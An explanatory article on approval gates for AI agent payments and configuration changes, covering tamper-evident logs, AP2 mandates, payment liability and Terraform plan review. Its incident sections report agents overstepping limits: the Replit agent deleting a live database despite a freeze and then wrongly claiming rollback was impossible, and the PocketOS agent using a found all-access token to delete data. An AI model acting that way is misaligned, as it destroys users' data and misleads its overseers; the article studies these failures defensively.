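The manager and the bank would discover the deception if they compared roots. A log operator can make the comparison easy by publishing checkpoints, each containing the current root, the number of entries and the log's signature. If the operator publishes them in one place that everybody reads, it can't give the bank a different checkpoint from the manager's.

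Alternatively, the company can use witnesses. A witness is an outside organisation that keeps the last checkpoint it accepted, requires a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the next, and signs the new one if the proof is correct. The bank then accepts only checkpoints with enough witness signatures. Schrock says the witness should also check the log's signature first. Witnesses count as independent only if they are managed separately, control their own keys and cannot be disabled together by a single fault, so three servers in the same company count as one witness at most.

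The manager and the bank should also rely on the same group of witnesses, because with two entirely separate groups the company could show a different tree to each. If both require signatures from two of the same three witnesses, at least one witness must have signed for both, and an honest witness would have refused to sign the second version.

A small company can get much of this protection by emailing a checkpoint to its auditor every evening, though it could still rewrite the day's approvals until the email goes out. Crosby and Wallach instead have whoever submits an entry send the resulting signed root to the auditors immediately, before the submitter and the log keeper can agree to hide anything. In an approval gate, the manager's phone could send the root automatically.

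### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates, the files in which an authority attests that a public key belongs to a domain. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, but the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is evidence against the log if it later fails to prove that it contains the certificate.

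An approval log allows the same kind of search. The finance manager could receive a regular list of all approvals under her name and look for any she didn't give. This would expose an intruder who had enrolled a second key for her, even though that key's signatures verify.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. The architecture, known as SCITT, became RFC 9943 in June and is on the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track, whereas version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency is classed as experimental. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its registration rules, which must also be on the log, and then adds the statement. It returns a signed inclusion proof that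 anyone with the service's public key can check offline. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it proves only that the statement was registered and is separate from the approval receipt that contains the manager's signature.

The examples in RFC 9943 come from software supply chains, but a statement could also be a signed approval, as Schrock proposes. Birkholz and colleagues allow a recipient to check only the service's receipt and skip the issuer's signature. For a payment, the auditor should check both. An auditor who checks only the receipt is relying on the service to have verified the manager's signature, and the service has no information about whether she was entitled to approve 48,200 euros.

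### When both sides hold the key

The *aiAuthZ* gateway issues each receipt as a QR code containing a shared-key authentication code, which is computed from the user, the message and a hash of its content. Kodathala wanted receipts that could still be verified after everyday handling, such as being pasted into a support ticket as a screenshot. Across eight conditions with 25 trials each, an average of 94 per cent of the QR codes still verified, and the checker accepted none of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key. A digital signature over the image file verified only if the file was unchanged.

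The forgery test concerned outsiders who lack the key. The manager and the company both have it, so in a dispute between them, either could have made the receipt, as with single-use codes. A judge given the key could only confirm that the receipt's code is correct, which neither side denies. Kodathala acknowledges that the receipts don't give a third party the proof that a signature would.

These receipts survive screenshots because QR codes have built-in error correction, not because of the shared key. A common type of signature takes only 64 bytes and would also fit in a QR code, so a company can have a receipt that both survives a screenshot and stands up in a dispute.

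If a shared key protects a log's chain, only someone with that key can check the log. Schrock therefore bans shared keys from every step that an outsider has to verify. A signed log still needs witnesses, because its operator can sign two conflicting histories.

### Replaced keys and stolen keys

An auditor may examine the supplier payment three years later, when the manager has a new phone and a new key. The company therefore has to keep her old public key and the dates it was valid. In Schrock's draft, the list of approvers' keys is itself a Merkle tree, and every entry has a start and an end date. Adding a new key creates a new entry and ends the old one. The approval receipt includes an inclusion proof for the key, so the auditor can still check the key if the approval service no longer exists.

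The auditor compares those dates with the date in the approval, but a thief with an old key could write any date into a forged approval. A trusted timestamp prevents this backdating because an independent service signs a digest of the approval together with the current time, which proves that the approval existed by then. The registration time in a log serves the same purpose if an outside party runs the log or if witnesses promptly sign its checkpoints. A timestamp doesn't show how much earlier the manager signed, but Schrock's format sets an earliest possible time. The data the manager signs includes the hash of the log's most recent receipt, so she can't have signed before that receipt existed.

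Now suppose the company discovers on 20 March that someone has copied the manager's key. It is sure the key was safe on 1 March but doesn't know when it was copied.

- Approvals with an outside timestamp from before 1 March are still good evidence.
- Either the manager or the thief could have signed the approvals between 1 and 20 March. The signatures can't settle which, so the company has to go through the payments with her and look for other evidence.
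- From 20 March, the executor refuses the key.

If the signing key were stolen and there were no outside timestamps, every approval it ever signed would be in doubt, including those from years before the theft. An offline check also wouldn't reveal the theft. Schrock notes that a receipt would still pass this check if the company revoked the key an hour after the payment, so the auditor should also look at the current list of keys.

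A thief could also steal the log's own signing key. Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to go back to a point before the theft, set up a new key and issue new receipts from there. This breaks the rule that the log only grows, and anyone with a checkpoint from after that point will notice, so the service has to announce the rollback. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the witnesses' saved checkpoints can help the service choose the point, because the thief couldn't have changed anything recorded before them without producing a conflict.

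### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

Companies often have to keep records for years, but privacy law can require them to delete personal data. Crosby and Wallach cite a count of more than 10,000 US regulations on storing and managing data. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so in a simple tamper-evident log a lawful deletion looks the same as tampering.

The *aiAuthZ* gateway avoids the conflict by computing each entry's hash from the decision and a digest of the content. It encrypts the content and stores it separately. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. The old entry stays in place, and the chain still verifies. The company must also account for its backups, because the content can still be recovered if last month's copy and the key both exist.

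An unsalted digest may reveal content the company meant to delete. The company should therefore salt the digest, as Schrock's receipts do for account numbers, and delete the salt along with the content. The entry may still name the approver, and whether the company may legally keep that name depends on the country and the purpose. Kodathala's software tests show only that the chain remains intact after a redaction.

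If a company deletes the account number, the auditor can no longer recompute the action digest, and the log then shows that the manager approved something at 14:07 but not what. The company should therefore try to keep the details for as long as anyone can still dispute the payment.

Crosby and Wallach offer another method, in which old entries are removed from the log altogether, with proof that an agreed rule allowed each removal. They do this by adding attributes to the hashes in the tree. For example, each hash could carry the latest retention date of the entries below it, so an auditor could see that a deleted branch contained nothing the company still had to keep.

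If an outside service runs the log, the company can keep personal data in its own systems by sending the service only hashes. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares such a log with neighbouring systems may still be able to work out the order of events.

### No record, no action

Even a tamper-evident log is no help if the software acts on an approval without recording it. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (ADR-132, 2026) describes this fault in an extension that runs AI agents inside TYPO3, a system for managing websites. When a person approved an agent's tool calls, the extension tried to save the approval, but if saving failed, it logged a warning and continued. An agent could therefore make an approved destructive change with no record of who had approved it. The extension already stopped with an error if it couldn't save the record of a change, but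 that check ran after the change, and the developers hadn't applied the same rule to approvals.

Since August, the function that saves the approval has reported whether it succeeded. If the save fails and any of the tool calls would change something, the software runs none of them and returns the request to the waiting list for a person to review again. It treats an unknown tool or an unreadable call as one that would change something. The person's decision must also include a digest of the calls they reviewed, because one of the extension's two interfaces could previously approve calls it had never displayed.

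The developers made two exceptions. Calls that only read data go ahead without a saved approval, since they change nothing and a broken log would otherwise block harmless work. A refusal also takes effect even if the software can't save it. Ignoring the refusal would leave the dangerous request open for somebody else to approve, which is worse than losing the name of the person who refused.

A payment gate should follow the same rule and save the signed approval before the executor contacts the bank. A failed log then stops all payments, so an attacker who can bring down the log can block them. The company can reduce this risk by saving the approval in its own database first and letting the witnesses sign later. For very large payments, it may prefer to wait for the outside receipt.

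### Payments that never reached the log

A log preserves false statements as well as true ones. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it. If the forged letter deceived the manager, the log will contain the fraudster's account number, the manager's genuine signature and a correct proof. The entry would be the same whether she had compared the account number with the contract or tapped "approve" without reading the number.

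No proof can reveal an event that nobody entered in the log. Crosby and Wallach's design depends on whoever submits an entry to do so correctly, and an issuer in SCITT can register some statements and hold back others. If an employee pays a supplier directly through the bank's website without anyone recording it in the approval log, the log still has no gap in its numbering and passes every check.

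The bank statement can reveal a payment with no matching approval, because the company doesn't write the statement. Every payment above the threshold should match exactly one used approval, with the same amount and account number. Schrock treats a missing receipt, where the policy requires one, as evidence that someone bypassed the approval gate. Someone other than the person who runs the gate should compare the statement with the approvals.

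## How are payments by agents approved?

So far, the finance manager's approval has stayed inside her company, which runs the gate, holds the list of keys and keeps the log. When an agent buys from a shop, the shop, the card issuer and the payment processor also need evidence that a person agreed, but they can't inspect the company's gate. Several payment protocols now give them a signed record they can check themselves.

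The record's contents depend on whether the payer is present when the agent pays. If present, the payer confirms a single payment with its final amount and payee, as in the gate described so far. Otherwise, the payer signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of shops, and the agent later pays within them. In that case, nobody looks at the actual payment before the money leaves, so the payer's protection depends on how precise the limits are and whether anyone checks them.

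### AP2 and its mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both cases. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for payments made while the payer is absent. It also replaced the original "intent" and "cart" mandates, names that older articles use.

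AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates, or signed authorisations. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider (the firm that supplies the payer's card or account details), the payment network and the merchant's payment processor.

The payer approves both on a "trusted surface", AP2's term for the screen that shows the approval card and obtains consent. No language model may run this screen. Merchants and payment firms may use language models elsewhere, but they must check mandates with deterministic code.

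| | Payer present | Payer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the payer sees | The final basket, price and payment method | The limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| What the payer approves | "Closed" mandates for this purchase | "Open" mandates that contain the limits |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, after the payer consents | The agent, with its own key |
| What the merchant and payment firms check | The signature, and the match with the basket | Also the link back to the open mandates, and every limit |

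With the payer present, a purchase runs as follows in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

1. The merchant signs the final basket.
2. The trusted surface shows the payer the basket and the payment method, verifies who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
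4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
5. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the hash of the merchant's signed basket, so a payment mandate for one basket doesn't match another. The payment firms can check this link without seeing what is in the basket. Somebody could otherwise guess a common basket and compare hashes, so AP2 requires merchants to use a signature scheme that adds fresh randomness, which acts like a salt. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 works alongside, the checkout mandate also covers the merchant's signature, and all parties write their data in the canonical form of RFC 8785.

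The trusted surface may sign these mandates with the payer's own key, or with the key of an "agent provider" that merchants and payment firms have put on a list of trusted companies. A mandate signed with the provider's key shows only that the provider vouches for the payer's consent, which is little help to the payer when her dispute is with the provider.

### How does an agent pay within signed limits?

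If the payer will be absent, the trusted surface shows her the limits, and she approves open mandates that contain them. The open mandates also name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. Once the agent has found a suitable basket, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends both kinds of mandate to the merchant and the payment firms. The agent's signature counts only if the payer's mandate names that key and the purchase stays within every limit.

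Suppose the finance manager wants an agent to pay one supplier's monthly invoices for a year. AP2 started with cards, and direct bank transfers are still only planned, but its limits would apply to this task as follows.

| Limit | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | This supplier only | A reliable identifier for the supplier |
| Amount range | At most 50,000 euros per payment | The payment itself |
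| Payment instrument | One company account | The payment itself |
| Execution date | Between January and December | The payment itself |
| Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 times | A record of earlier payments |
| Budget | 400,000 euros altogether | A running total of earlier payments |

The checkout mandate can also limit the merchants and the items. In an example from AP2's documentation, the payer accepts either a red or a blue pair of shoes, together with one kind of socks. A basket fails if it contains both pairs of shoes or lacks the socks.

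These limits work only for conditions that a program can evaluate. The documentation's example is a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. A merchant's software can check the price, but it can't check "close to the main stage" unless the mandate lists the acceptable tickets or somebody defines a new kind of limit with a rule for evaluating it. Otherwise the agent decides which tickets are close enough. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's wishes can refuse to proceed until the user returns and confirms the purchase.

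AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate for a pair of trainers lasts an hour. It also forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, because the payer could otherwise end up with two purchases. A hijacked agent would ignore that rule, so the credential provider has to record which mandates it has already accepted, much as an executor marks an approval as used.

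### What did the analyses of AP2 find?

Kodathala and colleagues tried to get payments past the signed limits in AP2's reference implementation, and the limits held in every attack. A misleading display name didn't redirect a payment, and the agent couldn't raise an amount or switch the currency. The two weaknesses they found were in parts that AP2 leaves to integrators, the companies that build it into their products.

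AP2's sample approval card showed the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signature covered the payee's identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the person approving. The budget limited total spending only if the integrator stored earlier payments and added them up. Otherwise, two payments each below the budget both passed, even if together they exceeded it.

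Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. Anyone who checks mandates can learn from two of those ten.

AP2's software matches merchants by identifier only if both records contain one, and otherwise compares their names and websites. This limits the good result of Kodathala and colleagues, because the identifier protects the payer only if both records include it. AP2's documentation marks the identifier as required, but its example list of allowed merchants gives only names and websites, so a developer who copied it would get the weaker comparison. A checker should refuse any merchant without an authenticated identifier.

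In AP2's chain of mandates, a payment made in the payer's absence has to fit both the open checkout she approved and the final basket. AP2's software can check both links, but a developer can call it in a way that checks only the first. Jiang and colleagues recommend verifying both before the credential provider issues a token. Software of this kind should run the complete check by default, so that a developer can skip part of it only by deliberate choice.

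The Agentic Commerce Protocol, one of the other three, requires an idempotency key on its ordinary web interface but makes it optional on its MCP interface. The key is a label that makes it safe to retry a request. A payment protocol should require the same protections on every interface.

These findings concern models, and the researchers stress that their number isn't the number of vulnerabilities in live services. They also tested their 13 new findings on three implementations of x402, a protocol for paying over the web. All 13 appeared in one implementation, but only five in all three. Of the other eight, two were blocked by extra checks in the other two implementations, and six didn't apply there because the software lacked the relevant feature.

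A mandate can also pass every check and still be wrong if something misled the agent before anyone signed. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies this stage. In one of its demonstrations, a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. The agent draws up a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee, and the approval screen presents both as room for changes at checkout. The user approves, the merchant charges $80, and all the signatures are valid.

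Their remedy starts with the screen, which should show the exact maximum instead of a general range and state plainly when the mandate allows any payee. It should also reject a maximum above the user's limit. For this check, the trusted surface must get the $50 limit directly from the user, since a figure the agent passes on may already be wrong. The merchant's text can supply a price, but it should never be a reason to raise a ceiling or drop a restriction.

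Aviv and colleagues make two further recommendations that apply to any payment gate. Software that expects the current version of the protocol should stop if the other side offers only an older one, because falling back could silently remove protections. If payment firms use risk signals, such as whether the payer has already passed an extra identity check, those signals must be signed and come from an authorised source, and the agent shouldn't be able to write them.

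The study lists 48 threats and rates eight as high in at least one kind of deployment. One researcher assigned the ratings. Eight independent raters then scored a sample of the threats and chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 cases. This is good evidence that people apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't measure how often such failures would happen. The researchers built their own AP2 deployments to test because no complete public one existed. They also wrote a scanner to help developers find these weaknesses. It detected between half and all of the relevant threats, depending on the deployment, so a clean scan is weak evidence of safety.

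### Verifiable Intent, Visa's rules and Secure Payment Confirmation

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has the same purpose as AP2's mandates. It links the user's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase in one signed record that merchants and banks can check.

A law firm's alert on Mondaq summarises Visa's requirements for companies that provide agent payments. A provider must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. It could use AP2 mandates as those records. Compliance probably protects the provider from Visa's fines, but not from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its instructions.

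An ordinary passkey doesn't display what it signs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises web technology, has addressed this with Secure Payment Confirmation. The browser itself opens a window showing the payee, the amount and the payment card or account, and includes these details in the data that the passkey signs. The page can't change what the window shows. In June 2023, the W3C made the specification a candidate recommendation, the stage at which it invites browser makers to implement it.

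This improves on the approval pages described earlier, provided that the agent doesn't control the browser. It helps less with the supplier payment, because the window identifies the payee by name or web address and leaves out the account number. The supplier's old and new accounts would look the same.

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, when it released version 0.2. Two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments, are continuing to develop the standard. An organisation that adopts AP2 now should expect the details to change.

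### GoCardless's test in Britain

GoCardless, a British company that collects payments from bank accounts, has built a simpler arrangement. Its *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes a donation to the food bank charity Trussell through a chat agent on a website. The payment took place under AI Live Testing, a programme in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, works with firms testing AI in real markets.

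The donor talks to the charity's agent, which opens a GoCardless form inside the chat when she is ready to pay. She enters and confirms her details there. She also approves one-off payments in her bank's app. The agent receives only status updates such as "payer confirmed". Two tokens protect the session, one for the charity's connection and one for the form, and the agent holds neither.

GoCardless doesn't know which language model a business will use, so it doesn't rely on the model for anything essential. Its own systems fix the amount before the conversation starts, collect the payer's details and determine whether the payment succeeded. The agent can still give a donor bad advice, but it can't change the amount, and any false claim that the payment succeeded would contradict the record.

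The bank's app is the strongest part of this design. It belongs to neither GoCardless nor the charity, and it shows the payer the payment a second time on a device that the charity's agent can't reach. The live donation didn't test the app because the donor used Direct Debit, a British system in which the payer authorises an organisation to collect money from her account. This authorisation can also cover later collections, so it is closer to a standing permission than to approval of one payment.

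Employees also tried to confuse the agent in almost 400 conversations, and it refused or returned to the subject each time. The company was testing its own product, though, and the test measured the agent's behaviour in conversation more than the security of the form. The approach doesn't work in voice-only channels, which can't display a form, and a fixed amount suits donations and catalogue prices better than invoices that change every month.

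### Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions?

In the United States, the rules depend on the kind of payment. Regulation E covers transfers from a consumer's bank account. According to Mondaq's alert, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials has in principle authorised its transfers, even those she didn't intend. She generally bears the loss unless she had told the bank that the agent was no longer authorised, or the bank broke its own security procedures.

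Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, protects the payer more. A card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If she succeeds, the card issuer credits her account and the merchant usually bears the loss.

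Business payments and wire transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if it was unauthorised. A company with an invoice agent will therefore probably have to pay for the agent's mistakes if the agreed procedure accepts any request with valid credentials and the agent holds those credentials.

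European law requires strong authentication, dynamically linked to the amount and payee, for most electronic payments that a payer starts remotely. A payer who is present can authenticate as usual, but if the payer is absent, the payment has to fit an exception. Banks may skip authentication for small sums, payees on the payer's list of trusted recipients, and series of equal payments to the same payee. Companies may use dedicated payment processes that the authorities consider equally secure. Payments that the payee collects, such as direct debits, follow separate rules. All these rules predate AI agents, and the exceptions are a poor fit for payments where an agent picks both the merchant and the price.

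European banks must normally refund a payment that the payer didn't authorise. A record that somebody used the payer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. But a payer who was grossly negligent can lose the refund, and a bank might argue that giving credentials to an agent counts as gross negligence. Businesses can agree to weaker protection in their contracts. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the present law. It would make banks refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, but that rule wouldn't cover a fraudster posing as a supplier.

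Britain kept its own version of the European authentication rules. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund up to £85,000 to many victims whom a fraudster tricked into approving a domestic transfer. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so it usually won't protect a company with a finance department.

None of these rules settles a dispute between a user and the company that provides the agent. According to the alert, American courts would decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The alert gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The booking meets every condition the user stated, but the user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable too.

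A signed approval makes part of such a dispute easier to resolve. If the payer signed a ceiling of $50 and the merchant charged $80, the record shows the excess and which firm should have refused the payment. If she signed for this exact payment, the record refutes a later claim that the agent acted alone, so a signature can also hurt the payer. The signature doesn't by itself determine who bears the loss, which depends on the law, the network's rules and the contracts. AP2 provides only the evidence and leaves dispute procedures outside its specification.

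A signature also doesn't resolve the question about the flight, because the signed limits show only what the user excluded, not what she would have excluded if she had thought of it. The alert therefore advises providers to state how much discretion the agent has and to ask for confirmation when a merchant or amount is unusual. It also recommends that a withdrawal of the agent's authority take effect before the next payment.

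### The supplier's new account

For the supplier payment, the choice of protocol matters little if the account number is wrong. AP2's merchant record contains an identifier, a name and a website, but no bank account, so a payment would still satisfy a "this supplier only" limit after somebody had replaced the account linked to that identifier. Even if the mandate includes the account number, the manager's signature is not evidence that the number belongs to the supplier.

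The bank can supply some evidence. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a euro transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. This catches an account in a stranger's name, but may miss one that a fraudster opened for a company with nearly the same name as the supplier. Companies can also opt out of the check when they send payments in bulk. A company that lets an agent pay invoices should keep the check on and have the gate stop the payment if the bank reports a mismatch or a partial match.

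The company still has to confirm the change with the supplier. Someone other than the person who changed the record should call a phone number the company had on file before the change and ask the supplier to read out its account number. Reading the new number to the supplier and asking whether it is correct is weaker, because a busy person may agree without checking. The phone number in the letter or on the latest invoice is no use, since a forger would have supplied that too.

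A signed invoice could replace the call only if the company had already verified the supplier's public key. Otherwise the company would have to make the same call about the key, because a fraudster who can send a convincing letter about a new account can also send one about a new key.

Although the gate can't perform this step itself, its policy can block every payment to a changed account until a named employee has recorded the call, including the time, the number dialled and the person who answered. The manager is asked for approval only after that, and the approval card can show her the record next to the new account number.

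If the company skips the call and the money goes to a fraudster, the company will probably bear the loss, because the manager authorised the payment and the bank sent it to the account she approved. In the United States, the receiving bank can generally rely on the account number even if the name on the payment isn't the account holder's. European law treats a transfer to the stated account number as correctly executed, although a bank that failed to do the required name check may be liable. The company usually still owes the supplier the 48,200 euros.

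## How are configuration changes by agents approved?

An approval card can describe a payment in a few lines, and a mistake costs at most the amount shown. Configuration changes are harder to judge. A system's configuration is the settings that determine, for example, who can log in, which computers can connect and where a program keeps its data. Changing one line can open a database to thousands of people or lock all of them out. The approver may not be able to tell the effect of a change from the command alone. For example, `terraform apply change.tfplan` might rename a label or delete every server a company has, depending on what is in the file.

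Configuration mistakes can also stay hidden longer than payment mistakes. A wrong payment appears on the bank statement, but a database that is open to the internet still works normally for its users. An approval system for configuration changes therefore has to determine what a change would do before requesting approval.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit is an online platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, he told the agent to stop making changes and gave eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

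The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent could write directly to the live database because the app used a single database for both development and real data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked and ignored an order not to proceed without human approval. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it. The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked, according to a post by Lemkin reproduced by LatestLY.

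Keeping the live database's credentials from the agent would have prevented the deletion. An approval gate depends on the same separation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating development databases from live ones. Replit now says the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and applies them only after the user approves.

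### Two deletions in 2026

One night in February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the live systems behind his online course platform while he was watching Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work (*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, 2026). He was using it with Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record of the systems it manages, called the state. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state on the old one.

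1. Without the state, Terraform assumed that nothing existed yet and started to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
2. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
3. The agent unpacked that folder, which replaced the current state with the old one. The old state described the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
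4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

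Grigorev had a chance to stop the command, but he based his decision on the agent's reason for it. A list of what the command was about to delete would have included the course database. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and reviews every plan himself. He also turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

Two months later, on 24 April, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers arriving to collect their cars. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the account of the hosting company, Railway, says the agent found an access token on the user's computer while working on an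 unrelated problem. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command straight to Railway.

Railway's website would have held such a deletion for 48 hours so that the user could undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted the data at once. Railway recovered the database and has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. An approval button on the website wouldn't have helped PocketOS either, so the check has to be in the service that carries out the deletion.

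### Approving a saved plan

Before making a change, Terraform can compare the written configuration with the existing systems and list what it would create, change or delete. An approval gate can use this list, called the plan.

1. The agent edits the description. The gate runs `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan`, which calculates the plan and saves it to a file. Read-only credentials are enough for this step.
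2. The gate shows the approver the plan in readable form, and the approver signs the digest of the file.
3. The executor checks the approval, then runs `terraform apply change.tfplan` with credentials that can make changes.

The last command must include the saved plan's file name, because otherwise `terraform apply` calculates a new plan, which may differ from the one the approver saw. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, guarantees that the changes in a saved plan match the approved ones, even if another machine applies them later. HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, so the agent must not be able to run the last step itself.

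A saved plan can go out of date while it waits for approval. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains how Terraform detects this. Each version of the state has a serial number, which increases with every new version, and an identifier called the lineage, which stays the same across versions. The saved plan contains both values. If someone approves a plan based on version 41 after another change has produced version 42, Terraform refuses to apply it, and the gate has to calculate a new plan and request approval again.

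This check covers only changes recorded in the state. If an engineer edits a firewall by hand in the cloud provider's console, the serial number stays the same. Terraform reports such edits when it calculates a plan, according to IBM's *New Feature*, but an edit made after that can go unnoticed. For important changes, the executor can calculate a second plan just before it acts and stop if the two differ.

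The plan file also needs protection. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that the file contains the full configuration, state and variables, which may include sensitive data. The gate should show approvers a readable version of the plan on its own page and keep the file out of emails and chat.

### One firewall rule

Suppose a company's reporting tool can't connect to the database of supplier records, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent changes one line. The executor would run this command:

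```
terraform apply fix-reporting.tfplan
```

The command reveals nothing about the change. The plan, slightly shortened, shows the difference:

```
  # aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.supplier_db will be updated in-place
      ~ cidr_ipv4 = "10.20.4.0/24" -> "0.0.0.0/0"
        from_port = 5432
        to_port   = 5432

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The rule controls which network addresses can connect to port 5432, the usual port for PostgreSQL databases. The old value, 10.20.4.0/24, covers 256 addresses inside the company. The new value, 0.0.0.0/0, covers every IPv4 address, about 4.3 billion in total. If the database also has a public address and a route to the internet, anyone on the internet can now try to log in.

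The change fixes the reporting tool, so a test of the agent's work would pass. The last line of the plan also makes the change look harmless, because Terraform counts resources and only one is changing. An approver who has learned to look for deletions would find none.

A better card would put the consequence first: "Any computer on the internet will be able to try to connect to the supplier database. Currently, only 256 internal addresses can." The gate can produce this without a language model, using a fixed rule that recognises 0.0.0.0/0 on a database port, fills in a prepared sentence and requires a stricter approval. The engineer can then refuse and ask for a rule that admits only the reporting tool's address.

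The database's exposure depends on its public address and route. The plan shows neither because neither is changing, so a good preview has to look beyond the changed lines. If the preview can't determine whether the database has a public address, the card should show that this is unknown, and the policy should treat the database as having one.

### Where previews fail

A plan describes changes to settings that Terraform understands, but it can't show what a script will do. If Terraform runs a script while creating a server, the plan shows only that it will create the server. The script could install a program or delete files on another machine. A gate can include the script's full text in the action digest, but the approver still has to read it to work out its effect. It is safer to keep scripts out of planned changes or to run them first in an isolated copy of the system.

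Some values don't exist until the change runs, and Terraform's plan marks them "known after apply". If a firewall rule will admit a server that Terraform hasn't created yet, the plan can't show the server's address. This doesn't matter for most fields, but when a field determines who gets access, the gate should split the change in two. In this example, it should create the server first, then ask for approval of the rule once the address is known.

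Effects outside the system are even harder to preview. A plan can show that a web address will point to a new server without showing that a customer's software still relies on the old one. It may not show which backups the cloud provider will delete along with a database. Previews of database commands have similar limits. From a count of the matching rows, an approver can see that a command would delete 40,000 customer records, but not that a nightly program will then cancel those customers' orders.

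Trying a change on a copy first can reveal some of these effects, as Replit's publish preview does. The copy must not be connected to real payment or email services, or the trial could charge customers. When a preview isn't possible, a delay before permanent deletion helps more than a longer card. Railway's 48-hour delay would have given PocketOS time to notice the missing bookings.

### Which changes need which approval?

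If every change needs approval, people soon approve without reading. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, therefore sorts actions by risk. Agents may read data without approval. Low-risk changes need one reviewer, while financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a separate channel. A companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, adds a middle level at which the agent acts and notifies someone. It also recommends an automated check that rejects forbidden actions before they reach a reviewer.

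Fixed rules should classify changes by risk, because a prompt injection could make a language model label a dangerous change as low-risk. AWS therefore allows a model's classification only as an extra input that fixed rules check again. The rules also have to take into account the values being set, because a firewall edit that admits one internal address is much less risky than one that admits the whole internet.

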